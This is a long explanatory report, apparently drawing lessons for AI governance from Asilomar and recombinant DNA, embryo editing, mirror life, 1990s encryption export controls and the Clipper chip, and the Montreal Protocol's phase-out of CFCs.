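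Evidence soon suggested that the original fears were exaggerated. The standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, survived poorly in the human gut, and in experiments on mice, a virus's DNA was far less infectious inside the bacterium than the virus itself. NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and made them easier to revise. In January 1980 it relaxed the physical precautions for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 from the rules.

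In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and a colleague proposed making the whole code voluntary. In February 1982 NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a milder revision, which kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH money. Regulators had begun with a strict limit and raised it as they learned, an approach close to the moving cap that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend. They could do so because carefully contained experiments were safe enough to allow and provided evidence about the danger.

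### Who decided, and what they left out

Many of the people who would live or work near the experiments had no say at Asilomar. Cobb writes that Berg seems to have largely chosen the participants himself. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter demanding public participation, but none of its members attended.

The argument moved to Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked whether such work belonged in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. The city council stopped the research for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research under rules somewhat stricter than NIH's.

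A wider group at Asilomar would therefore probably have reached much the same decision, although including more people might have spared biologists some of the fight that followed. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Fredrickson, who was director of NIH during that fight, recalls half a decade of recriminations in town meetings, courts and legislatures.

Local rules also covered private companies, which the federal guidelines did not bind. In 1982 a technician at Biogen, a Cambridge biotechnology company, poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink while the company was negotiating with the city over a larger plant. Biogen's president ended up sampling water from the sewers. Companies still came to favour local regulation, because investors wanted to know that a town would not suddenly shut a plant down. By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had rules on recombinant DNA,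 and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

The organisers deliberately kept weapons off the agenda. Baltimore told the meeting that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but that the meeting was not designed to deal with it. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against genetically altered weapons, but the organisers left that out. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) reports that five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus. By then, the Soviet Union had begun a secret programme to make weapons with recombinant DNA.

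The Asilomar statement's omission of biological weapons can be defended on the grounds that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered them, which was the reason NIH's committee gave in 1982 when it voted against adding a ban of its own. A sentence in the statement would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme. But the omission limits what we can learn from Asilomar, which showed that scientists would restrain themselves in open laboratories, where colleagues could see their work and most of them depended on public money.

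The organisers also set aside ethical questions, such as whether people should alter human genes. Many participants would have resisted limits based on anything but safety, and a broader agenda could easily have prevented any agreement in four days. This seems a fair defence of the meeting, but its narrow agenda left later scientists without an agreed answer on altering human genes.

At the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) called the process a remarkable success that led to human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops, but said that people at Asilomar had greatly overstated the danger. If so, the guidelines probably prevented few disasters. The better argument for Asilomar is that scientists took precautions when nobody knew the risk, and dropped most of them within seven years without losing the benefits.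 Because the danger turned out to be small, nobody learned whether biologists would have stayed away from a lucrative technique for decades.

### Editing human embryos

By 2013 scientists had developed CRISPR, a much cheaper and more precise tool for changing genes. Doctors can use it to treat a patient's blood cells without the changes passing to the patient's children, but a child born from an embryo edited early in development can pass the changes on to later generations.

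Scientists asked for a pause in 2015, as they had in 1974. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington stated that it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. The organisers supported laboratory research in the meantime.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but doctors already had safer ways to prevent him from passing it on. Chinese investigators said he had raised his own money and forged an ethics approval, so neither a funder nor a review board blocked him. He had broken ministry regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer calls the case a failure of governance,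 especially because other researchers had known about the work and not stopped it.

Some leading scientists called for a global moratorium in 2019, while others thought it would be unhelpful. Major reports by scientific academies in 2020 and the World Health Organization in 2021 did not strictly recommend one. The academies set out criteria for countries that decided to allow pregnancies with edited embryos. The disagreement was partly about whether parents should choose their descendants' genes, an ethical question that experiments cannot answer. This made it harder to settle than the disagreement over recombinant DNA, where experiments could show, for example, whether bacteria survive in the gut.

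The main restraint now comes from governments. In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five of those countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with possible exceptions, and none of the 96 explicitly allowed it. Some of these policies are only guidelines. China made the practice a crime in 2021. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending bills since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for clinical trials of the practice. Privately funded laboratory research on embryos is legal there.

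These rules, together with He's disgrace, may have had some effect. In the seven years after the twins were born, nobody announced another such birth, apart from that of a third child from He's own experiment in 2019. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to work on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would first study whether the procedure could be safe. A company that dislikes one country's law can look for a country with a more permissive one, and its customers can travel there.

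### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms, which could make it extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium would find less to eat, but if it could survive at all, it might infect people, animals and plants with little resistance.

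In December 2024 a group of scientists published this warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the organisms would not be exceptionally dangerous. According to JCVI, an American genomics institute, several of the scientists had once hoped to create them. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that the group asked funders not to support the work and other researchers to pause it.

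Some of the danger from mirror bacteria is uncertain, and cautious experiments may not resolve the uncertainty as they did for recombinant DNA. Scientists can test how immune cells react to single mirror molecules, but they would have to make a mirror bacterium to fully test whether it would spread through forests and oceans.

The appeal has met with little resistance so far. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have confirmed they will not fund attempts to create mirror life, and that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying. The European Union, the United States and China had all funded mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019, according to BBC Science Focus. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* calls for international guardrails well before anyone can make such an organism, and UNESCO's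 bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. Two non-governmental groups, an American security organisation and a Chinese arms control association, jointly stated that such organisms should never be created, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

The strongest official step is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, which bars federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. As in 1976, the penalty is the loss of public money. Scientists who fail to recognise and report that their work has become prohibited research can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funds must report prohibited research that others pay for, but stopping it at wholly private laboratories would require a new law. The policy also does not restrict purely computational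 work unless it involves certain foreign institutions or people, so researchers may still design dangerous organisms on a computer.

Scientists disagree about how early to stop. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a 2026 Straits Times commentary from the National University of Singapore, points out that the techniques that could lead to a mirror bacterium also produce mirror molecules, which break down slowly in the body and could make long-lasting drugs. It favours closer scrutiny as research gets nearer to a living organism. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the science foundation GESDA, argued at a Geneva panel for a few narrow red lines rather than sweeping global rules, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

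### Laboratories, money and enforcement

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Heritable embryo editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | A small but growing number of laboratories | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Nobody yet |
| Commercial reward | None yet, but large in prospect | Possibly large, from prospective parents | Almost none for the organism, substantial for mirror molecules |
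| Who could enforce restraint | NIH and other public funders, and some towns | National governments and medical regulators | Public and private funders; few laws |

He Jiankui's experiment shows how little a broad consensus helps when one determined person has the equipment and the money. Berg's committee also depended on voluntary agreement, but the scientists it addressed were a fairly close community, and many of them would soon need NIH's approval for their next grant. Companies did not depend on NIH grants in this way. Within a few years they accounted for at least 95 per cent of the use of recombinant DNA around Boston, where local governments had to do much of the regulating.

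Restraint over mirror life requires little sacrifice at present because no laboratory has to close a working project. The scientists who issued the warning estimated in 2024 that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take major investment, which gives funders unusual influence. That influence will shrink if the work becomes cheaper. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that sufficiently powerful AI could greatly shorten the timeline. Restraint will also require more sacrifice if funders draw the line earlier, for example at a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A working mirror ribosome would be a large step towards a mirror bacterium, but drug companies could also use it to make mirror proteins cheaply.

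## Encryption and the limits of export controls

In the 1990s anyone with a home computer could copy an encryption program in minutes, whereas making a mirror bacterium would take years of costly laboratory work. For most of that decade the United States used its arms export laws to try to keep strong encryption from foreigners. It also tried to persuade Americans to use encryption that the government could unlock. That effort failed, and the government dropped most of the export controls in 2000, though by then it had probably gained several years of easier eavesdropping.

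### Why key length matters

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure, called an algorithm, and a secret number, called a key. Only someone with the right key can recover the message. If the algorithm has no flaws, an eavesdropper can do no better than try one key after another.

An encryption key of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a 40-bit key in eight days on a single $83,000 computer, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by an expert committee of the National Research Council. The computer tried about 830,000 keys a second.

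| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ years |

A computer a million times faster would try every 56-bit key in about a day but would still need about $10^{19}$ years to try every 128-bit key.

### How cryptography left government hands

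Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes. Users had to share a key in advance, which was impractical for strangers. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University began public-key cryptography outside government by publishing a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap.

A toy example shows how it works. Alice and Bob openly agree on a prime number, $p = 11$, and a base, $g = 2$. Alice picks a secret number, 3, works out $2^3 = 8$, and sends Bob the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 8. Bob picks 9, works out $2^9 = 512$, and sends the remainder, 6. Alice then raises Bob's 6 to the power of 3, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power of 9. Both get a remainder of 7, which is their shared key, because

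$$(g^a)^b = (g^b)^a \pmod p$$

An eavesdropper sees 11, 2, 8 and 6 but neither secret number. She could find the secrets by trial and error because these numbers are so small, but nobody knows how to do it in any useful time on an ordinary computer when the prime is well chosen and about 600 digits long.

British government mathematicians had discovered similar methods a few years earlier and kept them secret, but the Americans still found them independently. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, then tried to slow the public research. Vermeer recounts that it failed to get the National Science Foundation to stop paying for work on cryptography. An NSA employee also warned a professional society of engineers that a planned symposium could break the arms export rules. The press reported the warning and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency began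 talking to universities instead, and the universities agreed that it had a legitimate interest in reviewing some research. Vermeer thinks the controls worked best while this consensus lasted. It ended as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption and companies felt excluded from the decisions.

### Encryption as a munition

American law classed most encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad and could not challenge a refusal in court. Like Britain's old bans on exporting machinery, the rules did not restrict use at home. Senior intelligence officials accepted that encryption would eventually spread, and the National Research Council concluded that the controls were meant to delay it. Licensing also let the government learn in detail how new products worked.

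From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. If the software used a public-key method to exchange keys, the large number the method relied on could be no longer than 512 bits, or about 155 digits. The Council found no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Products made only for banking could have keys of any length.

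The export limits weakened encryption inside the United States too. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a boxed version domestically with keys of up to 128 bits. Foreigners could download the internet version, so it had only 40-bit keys, and most Americans used it because it was easier to get. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad and rarely wanted to pay to support two versions of a product. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this effect as partly deliberate, because the government had no legal limits on domestic use and so tried to use the export rules to influence what Americans could buy.

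### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would scramble calls with a 56-bit key. Blaze, who was a young researcher at AT&T at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. In April 1993 the White House presented the result, the Clipper chip, as a voluntary product that would protect privacy better than many others on the market while preserving lawful wiretaps (*Statement by the Press Secretary*, 1993).

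Each chip had a permanent key, and two agencies would each hold half of the information needed to reconstruct it. The chips in two telephones encrypted every call with a new 80-bit key. Before the conversation began, each chip also sent a 128-bit block containing its serial number, an encrypted copy of the call's key, and a 16-bit checksum for detecting errors. Police with a wiretap order would record the block and take the serial number to the two agencies, whose halves would together reconstruct the permanent key and so unlock the call's key.

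The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it received a block with a valid checksum, which was meant to stop people from leaving the block out. But the chip could not check whether the encrypted key inside the block was genuine, because it did not have the other chip's permanent key. Blaze found that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about $2^{16}$, or 65,536, attempts. The call would then have strong encryption, and the police could not use the block to decrypt it. The New York Times reported his discovery on its front page in 1994.

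Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even without this flaw. Criminals had no reason to choose encryption that the government had announced it could unlock. A database of everyone's keys would have been a tempting target for spies. The Clipper telephone device cost more than $1,000, while software encryption was becoming almost free. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip.

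The government continued to seek access to encryption keys. Under rules issued in 1996, companies could export encryption of any strength if officials could recover the keys. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they promised to develop a key recovery system.

### PGP and foreign products

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email and files. In 1991 a Senate bill included a non-binding passage in favour of requiring manufacturers to give the government access to encrypted messages. Zimmermann said in a court declaration, published by the digital rights group EFF, that he released PGP to make strong encryption widely available before it could become illegal. Friends put it on the internet in June 1991, and it soon spread abroad.

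Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether Phil Zimmermann, who created the encryption program PGP, had broken the arms export law. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, according to his lawyer (Dubois, 1996, *News Release*). Zimmermann writes that the investigation made PGP more popular (2021, *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*). A retired NSA scientist later told him that the agency had worried most about the published source code, the program's human-readable form, because it would teach many others to write encryption software.

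In 1994 officials also decided that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could leave the country freely, but that a disk with the same programs needed a licence. Typing in the programs from the book took time, so the distinction could cause some delay, but a single copy abroad was enough to supply everyone else. Nobody could recall the copies, and the same is true of downloadable AI models.

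Foreign companies were also making encryption products. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong algorithms, nearly all of which allowed keys of more than 100 bits. A group that campaigned against the controls paid for part of the survey, and a count of products does not show how many people used them. The National Research Council had looked at brochures collected for an earlier version of the survey and found some poor designs, including a British product that accepted a key one character long. But it did not think comparable American products were better on average.

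### Online commerce and the National Research Council

In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days and about 120 workstations to break the 40-bit encryption on a test order to Netscape's online shop. Few thieves would have spent that long on one credit card number, but the demonstration persuaded many people that exportable encryption was too weak for business.

Some foreign companies profited from the American export rules. Hoffman and colleagues quote a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German firm that could offer banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 Brokat had half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the rules cost American companies much more than encryption sales.

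The National Research Council's report came out in 1996, when officials often defended export controls by citing secret information. Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without that information. The report's summary said wide use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run" and would do more good than harm. It pointed out that encryption also prevents crime by protecting trade secrets and power grids. The committee recommended keeping the controls but making 56-bit products easy to export and relaxing the controls gradually after that, so that intelligence agencies would have time to adapt.

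### The Bernstein case

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials replied that he needed a licence to export his paper, program and written instructions. Under the rules, "export" came to include posting a program on the internet where foreigners could read it. Bernstein sued in 1995 and won repeatedly in the district court.

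On 6 May 1999, the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. The majority reasoned that the constitutional protection of free speech applies to source code because programmers read and write it to express ideas. The export rules made people get permission before publishing, let officials refuse on vague grounds of national security, and allowed no appeal to a court. The government had argued that it needed the controls because encryption could hide the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a working tool and only occasionally a form of expression.

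Bernstein's victory had little direct legal effect. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, and the government changed the rules before that happened. In 2002 a government lawyer said that officials would not enforce several parts of the new rules, and the district court then dismissed the case. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post, describes this as a government strategy of easing the rules whenever courts were about to strike them down. A similar ruling by another appeals court, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, survived.

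### The relaxation of 2000

The Clinton administration announced looser encryption export rules in September 1999, four months after the Bernstein opinion and three months after Hoffman's team presented its survey to Congress. Industry had also been lobbying for years, so it is hard to say which pressure mattered most. The rules took effect in January 2000. After a technical review, companies could sell encryption with any key length to private customers in almost any country, according to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy* (2000). They could also sell ordinary retail encryption products to foreign governments.

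The government had stopped trying to keep strong encryption from the foreign public, but it kept some controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* lists reviews before sale, reports after sale, and licences for some sales of strong encryption to governments and armed forces. FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products*, written by lawyers, complained that the rules were still enormously complicated.

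### Did the controls fail?

Export controls completely failed to stop strong encryption from spreading, but they were more successful at delaying it. The National Research Council found in 1996 that they had noticeably slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's sales of information technology, and few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software such as word processors and browsers. Most people use whatever security their software already has, so most of the world ended up with the weak encryption in American products.

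Nobody knows how long this delay was. The Council noted that few Americans used encryption either, though the law allowed it, so lack of interest was probably part of the reason. But the comparison is imperfect, because the export rules had weakened American products too.

The delay also partly affected the wrong people. Major powers designed their own codes, and a careful criminal could download PGP. The controls worked best against businesses and ordinary users, and perhaps against the less careful targets of American intelligence. Most of what the NSA learned from those targets is still secret, so outsiders cannot fully weigh the benefit of the controls.

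More is known about the harm the controls did, some of which became known only in 2015. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, studied the Diffie–Hellman method, which about two-thirds of the million most popular websites then supported. It found that 8.4 per cent of these sites would still accept the old 512-bit export version. An attacker on the network could alter a browser's opening message so that the site used this weak version. Most of the vulnerable servers shared the same prime number. After a week of calculation for that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. They called the attack Logjam, and browser makers soon blocked it.

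Engineers deserve part of the blame, since they had fifteen years to remove the export versions, but they would never have needed to build those versions without the controls. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to flaws found in 2023 in a radio standard that police forces use.

### The case for police access

Police and intelligence agencies have a serious argument for access to encrypted data. Courts have long been able to authorise wiretaps and searches, but strong encryption can prevent investigators from reading evidence even when they have a warrant. On this view, officials who ask for access want to keep a power they already have. The National Research Council accepted that encryption would significantly impair some investigations and prosecutions.

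For a long time encryption seemed to do little damage to police investigations. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when American police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and still got the evidence every time. These figures leave out any wiretaps that police did not attempt because they expected encryption, and they predate the messaging services that now encrypt by default. Blaze thought investigators coped because a readable copy of the data, or the key, nearly always existed on some computer they could reach. A company's servers were often the easiest place to look.

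End-to-end encryption removes that option, because only the users have the keys. In 2022 Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that end-to-end encrypts most of a customer's stored data, including backups, so that even Apple cannot read it.

### Britain's orders to Apple

In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data that users anywhere in the world had protected with this setting. Apple stopped offering the setting in Britain the next month, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings*. The order caused a dispute with Washington, and President Trump likened it to something one hears about with China. That autumn Britain replaced the order with one limited to British users (Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*).

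Apple challenged the new order in July 2026. A government spokesperson said that Britain supports strong encryption but that police must be able to access communications, when necessary and proportionate, to fight terrorism and child sexual abuse (Henrys, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge*). Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* (2026), Apple also argues that the law does not let the government dictate which security features the company offers, and that the government has singled it out among technology companies.

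Later that year a tribunal ruled that the government can no longer refuse to confirm that the order exists. The tribunal has not decided whether the order is lawful. A final hearing is expected in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*.

Governments that make such demands now put pressure on a few large companies that store data or carry messages for hundreds of millions of people, rather than trying to keep the mathematics from anyone. These companies are a much better chokepoint than the software was. A determined criminal can still encrypt a file with free software before uploading it, but many criminals use the default settings. Britain has already gained something from its order, even without getting a back door, because Apple can read ordinary backups and hand them over when the law requires it. The change has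 also left law-abiding British customers with less protection against hackers.

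## Ozone-depleting chemicals and the Montreal Protocol

The withdrawal of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is one of the most complete examples of rollback. By the 1980s these chemicals were in refrigerators, cars, furniture and spray cans all over the world. Governments ended almost all production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. It helped that CFCs had to be made in chemical plants, whereas anyone with a computer could copy an encryption program.

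### From spray cans to the ozone hole

Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, developed CFCs as refrigerants in 1928. At the time, refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers soon also used them as propellants in spray cans, as the gas in foam cushions and insulation, and as solvents for cleaning circuit boards.

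In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that this stability was dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. That light splits chlorine atoms off the CFCs, and the chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \to \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

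$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \to \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can react with more ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland had no measurements showing that the ozone layer had thinned. The chemical industry replied that nobody should restrict a useful product because of an untested theory.

Some governments acted anyway, starting with spray cans, which used about half of American CFCs. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community, which had large CFC exporters, settled for a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use. Aerosol makers could switch fairly easily to cheaper gases such as butane, and many Americans had already changed to roll-on deodorants. But other uses kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

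In 1985 British scientists at Halley, a research station in Antarctica, reported that the ozone overhead was thinning sharply each spring. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), the lowest reading over Antarctica fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 124 in 1985. A hundred units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick. The discovery alarmed the public, but scientists did not yet know that chlorine was the cause. The best evidence came from research flights over Antarctica in August and September 1987, and the results came out just after diplomats finished the treaty.

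### Timed cuts and new substitutes

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It limited both the production and the consumption of five CFCs, and it defined consumption by a simple sum:

$$\text{consumption} = \text{production} + \text{imports} - \text{exports}$$

Governments could therefore use factory and customs records to check compliance, without counting refrigerators. This was practical because relatively few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. The limits applied to new CFCs, so people could keep their old refrigerators until they wore out.

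The first cuts were modest, but members could tighten the timetable for a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote if they could not reach consensus. The new timetable bound every member, with no need for national parliaments to ratify it. Adding a chemical to the list required a formal amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

| Meeting | CFC limit for rich countries | CFC limit for poorer countries |
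|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from 1998 | Same cuts, up to ten years later |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 | None from 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996, with small exemptions | None from 2010 |

Substitutes made the faster timetable possible. DuPont had wound down its research on them around 1980 because it saw no market for chemicals that would cost more than CFCs. It restarted the work when regulation looked likely, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. Under a common deadline, its customers would have to buy something else, and its competitors could not undercut it with CFCs. The companies' main replacements were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less, and then hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage it.

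### Barrett's analysis of trade limits

The ozone layer protects every country, including those that do nothing to preserve it. A country outside the treaty could benefit from other countries' cuts and also take over the CFC business they gave up. To prevent this, the protocol barred members from trading CFCs, and many products containing them, with non-members.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), attributes the protocol's success partly to credible sanctions. As more countries joined, countries outside it had a smaller market, until staying out became almost impossible, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

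Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out his model, which takes the following form with slightly different symbols. There are $N$ countries, and $z$ of the others have already joined. A country that joins pays $c$ to give up CFCs, and its cut gives every country, including itself, a benefit $b$. Each country also gains $g$ from trade with each other country, but loses this if only one of the two is a member. Its payoffs are

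$$\text{join: } b(z+1) - c - g(N-1-z) \qquad \text{stay out: } bz - gz$$

Joining is at least as good as staying out when

$$z \;\ge\; \frac{N-1}{2} + \frac{c-b}{2g}$$

As an illustration, with invented numbers, take 11 countries with $c = 10$, $b = 4$ and $g = 1$.

| Other countries that have joined | Join, no trade limits | Stay out, no trade limits | Join, with trade limits | Stay out, with trade limits |
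|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | −16 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 26 | 32 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 | 34 | 40 | 34 | 30 |

Without trade limits, each country is better off by 6 if it stays out of the treaty, so no country joins and they all get nothing, although all 11 would get 34 if they all joined. With trade limits, the first countries to join lose even more than they would without the limits. But once eight countries have joined, the ninth neither gains nor loses by joining, and any that join after it gain.

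Trade limits do not guarantee cooperation. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit creates at best a coordination game, in which a country wants to join only if it expects enough others to. The protocol dealt with this partly by taking effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption.

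The trade also has to be valuable enough. If $g$ were 0.5 in the example, a country would need 11 others to join before it broke even, and there are only ten. Help with costs makes joining easier. If a fund paid 4 towards a country's cost of joining, the country would break even with six other members instead of eight.

The model treats all countries alike, which exaggerates the problem for rich ones. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty's benefits to Americans, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, were more than a hundred times its costs. The United States would have gained even by acting alone, so it hardly needed the threat of trade limits. The threat probably mattered more to exporters such as South Korea, which joined in 1992. Even for exporters, the limits were rarely tested, because most countries joined before the limits could do much damage.

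Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, is cautious about using trade restrictions elsewhere and warns that strong ones may lack credibility and legitimacy. A government that cuts off trade also hurts its own firms and consumers, so others may doubt that it will do so. The threat was fairly believable for CFCs because it covered a narrow group of goods.

### Time and money for poorer countries

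China and India were the most important countries still outside the treaty in 1989. They used few CFCs per person but expected to need many more refrigerators, and they did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. Developing countries with low consumption already had a ten-year grace period. In 1990 the treaty's members added the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching, for example by re-equipping a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

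Trade limits and payments arrived at nearly the same time, so it is hard to say which did more. The payments were probably decisive for China and India, since both countries had made them a condition of joining.

*Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory paper, argues that the grace period made the agreement unstable and that developing countries could have bargained for more money. The grace period allowed factories in some countries to make CFCs for years after production had ended in others, and in the mid-1990s smugglers brought large quantities into the United States. Russia, which had no grace period, missed the 1996 deadline and stopped production only in 2000, after foreign donors helped pay to close its plants. But no major country left the treaty, so the predicted instability did not become serious.

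In November 2026 members agreed on a $695 million package for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The previous three-year package was a record $965 million, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that the fund would need at least $1.23 billion this time (KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026)).

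### Has the ozone layer recovered?

Every country has joined the protocol, and according to the Ozone Secretariat, members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades and still leak from old insulation and landfills. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) reports that since about 2000, the level of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole.

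The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In November 2026 NASA moved the Antarctic date to the 2070s. The size of the hole in any single year is a poor guide to progress. The hole was unusually small in 2025 but the seventh largest in 48 years in 2026, when a strong polar vortex, a ring of wind around Antarctica, kept the air cold. The American weather and ocean agency NOAA (2026) reports that the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

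A NASA-led team estimated in 2009 that without any controls, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065. The team assumed that CFC production would grow by 3 per cent a year for decades, though governments would surely have reacted to the damage at some point. The estimate therefore overstates what the treaty prevented, but a delay of even ten or twenty years in controlling CFCs would have been very harmful.

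The HFCs that replaced ozone-depleting chemicals are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members of the Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which aims to cut HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2047. The amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

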